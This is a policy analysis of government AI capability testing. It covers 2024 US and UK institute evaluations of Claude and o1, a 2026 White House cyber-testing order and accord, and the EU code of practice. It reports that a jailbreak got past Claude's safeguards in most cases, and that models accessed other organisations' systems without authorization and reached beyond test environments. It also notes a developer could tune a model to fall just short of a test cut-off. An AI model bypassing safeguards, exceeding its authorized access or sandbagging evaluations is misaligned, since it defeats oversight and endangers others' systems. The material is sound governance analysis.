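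For many tasks, the institutes tested the model as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the tools it could use. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and included the result in its next message. This continued until the model solved the task or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the US institute's cyber tests of o1. Before running the full set of tasks, the testers practised on separate ones and adjusted their instructions to the model.

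The following scores come from two 2024 technical reports by US AISI and UK AISI, one on Claude and one on o1. The cyber rows show the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The row on improving machine-learning models uses a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (the best human result).

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
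|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the differences are small. Claude led on apprentice tasks by 36 per cent to 29, which is five tasks out of 14 against four. o1 did clearly better only on the American cyber challenges, where it solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them solved. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in only one. Its overall score was 45 per cent, but would have been about 35 per cent if the institute had used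 the average success rate of single attempts.

o1 may also have been at a disadvantage. The early version that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They worked around these faults but warned that a better-adapted version might score higher.

#### How the method changed the biology results

Only US AISI published biology results. It used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks, and compared the models with experts who had PhDs. US AISI and UK AISI found that Claude alone scored well below the experts on every set except one about reading tables. When the testers let Claude run programs for analysing DNA, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

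The results for o1 also depended on how many answers the testers collected. On 33 questions about molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA), o1 appeared weaker than the experts when the testers scored single answers, but it matched the experts when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The testers also rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that o1 had to supply its own answer, and its scores usually fell. Some of its wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 when the correct length was 379.

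On cloning, o1 would therefore have reached a threshold such as "performs at the level of an expert" under one scoring rule and missed it under the other. Neither rule is obviously wrong. A person planning to misuse the model could ask it the same question 20 times, just as easily as the institute could.

#### One model, tested twice

The upgraded Claude was the subject of the November report and a comparison model in the December one, so comparing its scores in the two reports shows how stable the tests were.

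| Test | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks for an apprentice | 36% of 14 tasks | 46% of 13 tasks |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | At most 49% |

The last December figure is an upper limit because 49 per cent was the best score among all the comparison models. The changes could reflect the use of a pre-release version of Claude in November, chance variation between runs, or the institutes' revisions to their software and perhaps their scoring between the tests. The differences would matter little in a research paper, but a rule restricting any model that could solve 40 per cent of the apprentice tasks would have exempted Claude in November and restricted it in December.

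In the December report, US AISI and UK AISI also give two different scores for o1 on apprentice tasks, 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results. NIST repeats the lower figure. The higher one may be right, since six of the 13 tasks is 46 per cent and no whole number of tasks gives 36. Depending on which figure is correct, o1 either tied with Claude or scored slightly lower. No consequence depended on the score, so nobody had much reason to resolve the discrepancy.

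### Whether the reports judged any model dangerous

The institutes did not judge whether either model had crossed a threshold. Both technical reports warn against treating the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They call the findings preliminary and partial, and add that estimating the size and probability of any risk would require considering other factors.

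The institutes compared new models with existing ones instead of using a threshold. US AISI and UK AISI explain that models that have been on sale for several months help to show what effect a new one might have in the world. This is close to measuring marginal risk against competitors' models, and the baseline rises as new models are released. The upgraded Claude was the new model in November, and by December it was part of the standard for judging o1. If both models had been dangerous, o1 would still have looked unremarkable next to Claude.

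UK AISI did have something that resembled a threshold, a scale of cyber skill from 0 to 6:

| Level | Skill |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security |
| 2 | Apprentice, with one to three years' professional experience |
| 3 | Practitioner, with three to ten years |
| 4 | Expert |
| 5 | Moderately resourced state |
| 6 | Well-resourced state |

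However, the scale rates tasks rather than models. Expert reviewers decided what level of skill a person would need for each task, but the institute did not set how many tasks a model must solve to be rated at that level. In the tests of o1, most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, two were at level 4, and none was at level 5 or 6. UK AISI considers automated tests of those top two levels inherently difficult to build. The tests could show that a model was weaker than a professional, but could not have identified one with the abilities of a state.

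The institutes came closest to a verdict when they tested safeguards. UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safeguards) that it had prepared for the previous Claude and left unchanged. The upgraded Claude complied with 77.8 per cent of a set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 97.8 per cent at least once in five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious queries. The American institute also bypassed the safeguards in most cases.

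Anthropic received the findings before release, and neither the summary nor the technical report mentions any change it made in response. Other models had the same weakness, and the institutes had not said beforehand what failure rate would be too high. They also declined to define harm. NIST states that what counts as a harmful request is "often subjective" and that companies and countries, including Britain and the United States, treat it differently.

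### How a government test becomes a common measure

A government test can become a common measure even without agreement on which score should prompt action. An institute builds the test and runs it on models from several companies under similar conditions. Once it publishes the scores, companies may quote them, and outsiders can propose cut-offs that no company has accepted.

Companies have begun to publish test results that can help define dangerous capability in cyberattack. In 2024 they did little with the institutes' results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions that both institutes had tested the model. OpenAI acknowledged their tests in its system card for o1 but wrote that they were "not included in this report". By April 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a score on "The Last Ones", the cyber range that UK AISI also used for Mythos Preview. Anterola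 and colleagues could base their proposed cut-off on it.

This is better evidence of a shared definition than similar wording in two companies' policies, because the number concerns a particular task and an outsider can compare it between companies. So far, its influence has been on what OpenAI publishes about a model.

Whoever designs such a test must also decide how much of it to publish. Anyone can repeat a public test, but its answers may end up in the next model's training data, and the model then scores well without having the skill. A private test avoids this, but everyone then depends on its owner. In 2024, the American institute used public benchmarks for cyberattack, biology and AI development, while 32 of UK AISI's 47 cyber tasks were private. Companies that let an institute control a private test must trust its staff to run it fairly and to keep giving them access.

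Common measures also become less useful as models improve. Models can now complete "The Last Ones", so UK AISI will need harder ranges to distinguish between future models, and results on a new range will not be directly comparable with results on the old one.

Other governments have had similar problems with testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, began joint exercises in 2024. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The developers had already published the weights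 of all three models, so the institutes did not have to negotiate for access and got no practice in agreeing on when a company should hold a model back.

### Whether shared testing produces shared definitions

The 2024 tests support the claim that people who test together come to use similar methods. For its cyber and AI development tests of o1, the US institute adapted public benchmarks to Inspect, the software that UK AISI had released. It also tried UK AISI's private jailbreak on Claude. It probably would not have had that prompt without an agreement to cooperate.

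Even when working together, the two institutes had not agreed on what counted as a successful attack. Both used the same jailbreak on the same model, with requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection. UK AISI scored each answer as compliant or not, while the American institute graded helpfulness from 1 to 5. A vague but relevant answer could therefore count as fully compliant under the UK method but score only a 2 under the American one. The institutes could have fixed this fairly easily, and they would probably not have noticed it without working side by side.

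Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, and it is greatest in biology, where developers most need a common test. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models in 2024. If the two governments have since developed a common biology test, they may have sound reasons to keep it secret, but then developers outside the agreements can't use it and the public can't check a company's claim against it. The same problem could arise for cyberattack as testing moves into classified settings. The White House adopted a classified cyberattack benchmark in June 2026.

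Even with secret testing, a few companies and officials might come to share a definition of dangerous capability, though outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. CAISI can run the same private test on models from all five of its partners, and those companies may learn what CAISI considers alarming and adjust their own tests to match.

The political objection is that any shared practice may not last. Within two years the American institute got a new name, new priorities and new terms with its first partners. When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, it promised close collaboration with the British institute, but its May 2026 announcement does not mention Britain. The omission is weak evidence of a rift, since cooperation can continue without being mentioned in a press release, but it fits a mandate that emphasizes American competitiveness. The technical work has survived these changes better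 than one might have feared. A definition with legal or commercial consequences would be more vulnerable to political change, because each new administration would have a reason to rewrite it.

The companies' influence over the tests is harder to see. *Safety first?*, a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that the voluntary regime limits the design of evaluations as well as access to models. Many evaluators told the institute that current practice suits companies better than it suits the public or regulators. Commercial incentives lead large developers to favour tests of performance and of problems that could embarrass them. Evaluators also struggle to tell whether a model has unforeseen capabilities when they don't know what is in its training data.

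This is a reason to be careful even where the tests converge. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to test its next model has an incentive to choose tests the company will tolerate and to describe the results without calling the model dangerous. The 2024 disclaimers are consistent with that incentive, but they are equally consistent with scientific caution, given how much Claude's scores changed in a month. With a legal right of access, the institute would no longer depend on goodwill, but it would still have to decide how many successes on a cyber range are too many.

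## The White House testing framework and accord of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to decide how capable of cyberattacks a model must be to get special government attention. Earlier voluntary agreements had either left that decision to the companies or not raised it. But the agencies were to use a classified test, and developers didn't have to take part. In September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that covers more kinds of harm but doesn't define a dangerous level of capability for any of them.

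### How the June order works

Trump set out the testing procedure in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that the administration had been more hands-off about AI until Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, which the company said could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace.

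Much of the order concerns defence. It directs agencies to protect government networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists and form a clearinghouse with companies to find and patch software flaws. The law firm behind Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) considers Section 3 the most consequential part for AI developers. It gave the agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

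1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model still under development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
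4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to setting the general level, to judging a particular model, or to both. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers, and the agencies need only consult its parent body, NIST.

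The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though some press reports describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days. Thirty days might be enough for a full expert assessment of the kind UK AISI runs, but they are a maximum. A developer could give the government two days, too few for such an assessment, and stay within the order's terms.

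The order also leaves a gap between the second and third steps. It provides for access to covered models, but the government can hardly determine that a model is covered without testing it first. Developers presumably give some access at the second step, when they ask whether a model is covered, but the order does not specify how much.

The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. An agency therefore cannot cite the section as authority to demand a licence, although Congress could still require one by statute. The order also does not require a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, even after the NSA has designated its model.

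Designation serves both to warn that attackers could misuse a model and to identify models that defenders should have early. Under a separate section, officials are to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models where appropriate, so that they can defend themselves. The two purposes may call for different cut-offs, because a model can be useful for finding flaws in a hospital's software long before it can break into a well-defended network by itself.

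### The draft that Trump shelved in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. He cancelled the signing at the last minute because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and thought it "could've been a blocker", according to Gold and Holmes.

Accounts of what changed his mind vary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which published the full draft, cites Politico reports that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony and that Sacks had spoken to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could help China catch up, and that a voluntary framework might become mandatory.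 On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wanted more government oversight and had urged Trump to sign.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, which Trump cut to 30, though some companies had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult. The remaining changes are trivial, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

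The shorter period reduces a possible delay for companies but leaves less time for slow tests and for patching flaws the model finds. It doesn't address Sacks's fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The clause against licensing was already in the May draft, in the same words. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the revision "a minor win" for the industry and thought the fear remained.

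### Whether companies can really decline

Developers welcomed the signed order. According to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic each called it an important step. They gave up little by supporting it, since they could still decide model by model whether to take part.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalty for staying out. But they warn that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. They also think the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,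 a think tank that favours light regulation, went further and called the order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction".

Other critics thought the order was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needs the power to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

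Thierer and Sanders could both be right. A company that sells to the government may feel informal pressure to accept a test, but if the test goes badly, the order gives the government no legal power to stop the release. The government would have to rely on the same informal pressure, which would be weakest on a developer with no federal customers.

### The framework becomes final but stays secret

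The 60 days ended on 1 August, and the agencies met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities, which matches the order.

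The White House discussed the framework with companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), which also covers smaller developers' complaints about the secrecy. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

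The White House had not published the framework by 10 September and did not respond to repeated questions, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The framework still appears to be unpublished.

Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive", but he did not say how the model had rated under the government's definition. OpenAI had meanwhile announced that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level in its own policy.

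### What a secret definition shares, and with whom

The classified benchmark could give the government and a few companies a common test and cut-off, which the Frontier Model Forum had not produced. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all submit their models, the NSA can apply both to each model, however much the companies' own policies on cyberattack differ.

Even these companies may not learn the definition. The order allows agencies to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a full account of the test or only a verdict. A developer told only that its model is covered cannot apply the definition in its own work. Companies also need people authorized to read the material, and Levi and colleagues advise them to consider obtaining security clearances, which is easier for large companies than for small ones.

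Outside researchers have no assured way to examine the test's method, and small choices in a method can change the result. The scoring rule did so in the 2024 biology tests of o1, which outsiders know because the American and British institutes published their methods. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar weakness, only people with access to the benchmark can find it.

Secrecy also prevents the public from seeing changes to the definition. The NSA could raise the cut-off after a company complained about a delay, lower it because an official wanted early access to a useful model, or make either change for good technical reasons. The public could not tell these cases apart, and the term "covered frontier model" would stay the same. Other governments could not see the changes either unless Washington shared the details, so Britain, for example, could not adopt the American cut-off from the published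 order alone.

Developers without access to the rules cannot tell beforehand whether the government would consider their models covered. Stan sees this as an advantage for incumbents, and has some reason to, since a company that has read the rules can plan a release around them. Excluding many open-source developers is also a safety problem, because they cannot recall a model after release and so have the greatest need to know about a dangerous capability beforehand.

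#### The security case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify parts of the process, though the order does not give them. Realistic test tasks may include unpatched software flaws or methods that the NSA uses against other countries, and publishing them would help attackers. Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data and make its scores unreliable. A developer that knew the exact tasks and cut-off could train its model to fall just short of designation without making it any safer.

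Results can be sensitive too. If a list of unreleased models with exceptional hacking ability were published, foreign intelligence services would know which ones were worth stealing. Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to hand over models before release. The order therefore makes government access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

These are strong reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they don't justify withholding everything else. In 2024 UK AISI kept most of its cyber tasks private and still published models' scores and the skill levels it used to rate tasks. The American government could likewise publish a description of its threshold, its general method and, once a covered model was on sale, that model's designation. An attacker would gain little from any of these.

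Whether to publish the cut-off number is a harder question. A rule such as "half the tasks" would not by itself help anyone attack a network, but it would help a developer aim just below the line. The public would also learn little from it without some account of how hard the tasks are. There is a reasonable argument for withholding the number if someone independent of both the NSA and the companies can check it, but the order does not provide for such a check.

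The order also requires less secrecy than the White House has chosen. It calls for a classified benchmarking process but describes the framework only as voluntary. The rules on how a company applies, how long the government takes and how it protects a model are ordinary administrative terms. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that wrote to the White House asking for the framework, told CBS News that the public has "a right to know" how the government interprets the law on these issues.

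### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, though both had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

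ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
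- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find

The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas the controls should cover, while the June order covers only cyber capabilities. The accord doesn't mention nuclear weapons or automated AI research, although the wording "areas like" leaves room for both.

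The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine links this promise to incidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Unlike a dangerous-capability threshold, the promise applies to what a model does rather than what it is able to do. It is still the closest thing in the accord to a cut-off, because a single unauthorized intrusion would break it.

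The accord sets no threshold or test for anything else. The internal team and the auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop 60 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the auditor finds that it does, the filter is operating as intended. The auditor may think 60 per cent is far too low, but the accord provides no standard on which to base an objection.

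The audits could still be an improvement. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 scored zero for involving internal auditors. If the six signatories carry out the accord, each will have someone outside the development team and someone outside the company checking whether its safeguards work. These checks would be more useful if the companies published the findings, but none of the four layers includes a promise to publish anything.

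The signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they committed themselves to the steps whether or not this happens. The wording is more tentative than in 2023, when the White House called voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Still, six companies have now signed up to particular measures and conceded that a law requiring them might be sensible, which would make it awkward for them to claim later that the same measures were unworkable.

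### How people read the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and companies that ignore it face no legal penalty. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

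Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways positive and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

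Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw a change of direction since June, with Trump first arranging for the government to scrutinize frontier models because of their cyber risks, then endorsing corporate "self-policing" in response to growing concern about safety.

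The contrast is easy to exaggerate, since the June framework was also voluntary and the accord did not repeal it. They differ in who does the checking. Under the framework, the NSA decides whether a model is covered, whereas the accord lets each company choose the auditor that assesses it. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as Aguirre and others who want the government to be able to block releases might point out.

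### Deadlines set in December

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around 1 February 2027.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives most of the dates they agreed on. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House's statement on technical controls.

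| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

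These dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. It is also unclear from the White House's statement whether the companies will adopt one set of minimum standards or write their own. A common set would be the accord's first shared standard, but it would cover a company's controls and would not necessarily specify when a model is dangerous.

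At the same meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government was evidently willing to judge a particular capability publicly, but the passages Reuters quotes do not include a standard for doing so.

### The two instruments compared

| Part of a definition | June order and August framework | September accord |
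|---|---|---|
| Domain | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, plus unintended access to systems |
| Threshold | Not public | None |
| Test | Classified benchmark | None specified; an auditor checks each company's controls |
| Cut-off | Not public | None, except that models must not access systems in unintended ways |
| Consequence | Voluntary early access for the government, then for trusted partners | The company must fix the problems that it or its auditors find |

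The June order provides for a common test and a verdict, but it doesn't require a developer that receives the verdict to make its model safer. The accord commits companies to fixing problems but doesn't give them a common way to decide what counts as one. The signatories could have linked the two by promising, for example, that designation as a covered frontier model would trigger a specific audit or a limit on access, but none of the accord's four layers mentions designation or government testing.

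A law based on either document would also have that document's weaknesses. If Congress wrote the four layers into law unchanged, companies would be legally required to undergo audits but could still disagree about which models were dangerous. A bill in Congress would make government review compulsory, and if that review relied on the classified benchmark, a developer might have to hold back a product because of a cut-off it could neither read nor challenge in public.

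## The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code covers dangerous capabilities and, like the September accord, is voluntary. Companies have binding duties under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, whether or not they sign the code. Independent experts prepared the code to help companies show that they comply with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

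### How the code fits into the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Like the White House commitments of 2023, this definition compares a model with the frontier, so a capability that is high-impact this year may not be once better models appear. The Act relies heavily on its presumption that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

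Article 55(1) gives four duties to providers, the companies that put such models on the market. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarizes them:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

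None of these duties specifies how capable a model must be before its provider has to restrict it.

Article 55(2), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The code gives no such presumption, and its text states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A provider that uses neither the code nor a standard must show by some other adequate means that it complies.

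The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help all providers of general-purpose models meet Article 53. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers with duties under Article 55, as the European Commission explains on its page about the code.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the same four "specified systemic risks" for all signatories.

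| Risk | How the code describes it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" |
| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Cyber offence | Enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure |
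| Harmful manipulation | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Three of the code's four risks correspond roughly to the domains on which the Frontier Model Forum saw consensus, and the fourth, harmful manipulation, is an addition. The leading companies treat automated AI research as a separate domain. The code lists it as one possible source of risk, and the definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models.

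These descriptions are vague, like many company thresholds. They don't quantify "significantly", and "malicious actors" could be teenagers or intelligence services. The code describes an attacker precisely only in its provisions on protecting a provider's own systems, where a "non-state external threat" is comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The drafters could have written a similar profile of the people a model might help, but they left this to each provider's risk scenarios.

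Signatories cannot drop any of the four specified risks, which include cyber offence, and must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Anthropic signed the code, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. It may meet the code's cyber requirement through the risk tiers in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

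### What each provider decides for itself

Under Measure 4.1, a provider must write "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and describe model capabilities, though they may include other factors. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justifies that method, and adds a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to draw out all of a model's capabilities.

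The glossary defines neither "acceptable" nor "measurable". A provider may also express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Two providers could probably both comply while using very different cut-offs on the same test.

| Part of a definition | Common to all signatories | Left to each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The four specified risks | Any further systemic risks it identifies |
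| Threshold | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them unreached | The number and wording of the tiers |
| Test | Rules on rigour, elicitation, staffing and outside evaluators | The tasks and the procedure |
| Cut-off | None, although a safety margin is compulsory | The result that counts as reaching a tier, and the size of the margin |
| Consequence | No further development, sale or use until the risk is acceptable | Which risks are acceptable, and which safeguards make them so |

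The rule about an unreached tier is useful because it requires a provider to define a higher tier once a model reaches its highest one. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, the highest in its April 2025 framework. To follow the code for Astra, OpenAI would have to define a more dangerous level of ability. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a single cyber threshold, so Google DeepMind would have to do the same once a model reached it.

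Under the code, providers choose the level of risk they accept and must approve their framework at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. They may still update the framework "as appropriate", so a company could loosen a risk tier shortly before a release. It would have to record its reasons and show the new text within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an important safeguard in making providers fix their criteria beforehand, but it overstates the constraint when it says they cannot adjust those criteria when they want to release a particular model.

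The code also leaves the question of marginal risk partly open. A provider may skip outside evaluation for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", such as one on sale before July 2025 whose risks give no cause for concern. The provider must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, which is unlikely if the model is a rival's closed one. Comparison is easier for security, because a provider need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Measure 4.1 does not settle whether a provider may call a risk acceptable because competitors already pose it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have clauses that take competitors into account, but Measure 4.2, which bars providers from proceeding with unacceptable risks, has no exception based on competitors.

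### What the drafters took from earlier texts

The chapter does not mention the Seoul commitments. It bases its four risks partly on "international approaches", citing Article 56(1) and recital 110 of the Act. Some of its wording resembles texts written before Seoul. Its definition of cyber offence includes vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and "operational use", which is similar to the list in the White House commitments of July 2023. Its phrase about barriers to entry for weapons resembles one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The texts share some vocabulary, but the drafters could have found such phrases in many places, so it is unclear who borrowed from whom.

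The chapter's structure is better evidence that the drafters chose the method the leading companies already used. Each signatory adopts a safety framework, sets capability levels, matches them with safeguards, and stops if the remaining risk is too high. Companies promised nearly the same at Seoul, and Anthropic's first policy had most of these elements in September 2023. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risk, which they could do without any of these steps.

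The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups nine months before publication, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. That was about five months after the Seoul summit, late enough for them to know what had been agreed there. They revised the chapter over several rounds with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They call it "the best framework of its kind in the world", which suggests that they saw it as an improvement on an existing type of document. METR's example safety framework (2025) shows how close the code and company policies had become, since it draws mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's own survey of those policies.

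### Where the code goes further

Outside evaluation is one of the code's clearest advances. Providers must have independent evaluators test a model unless it is no riskier than a safe reference model or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Providers must give evaluators enough access, information, computing power and time, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

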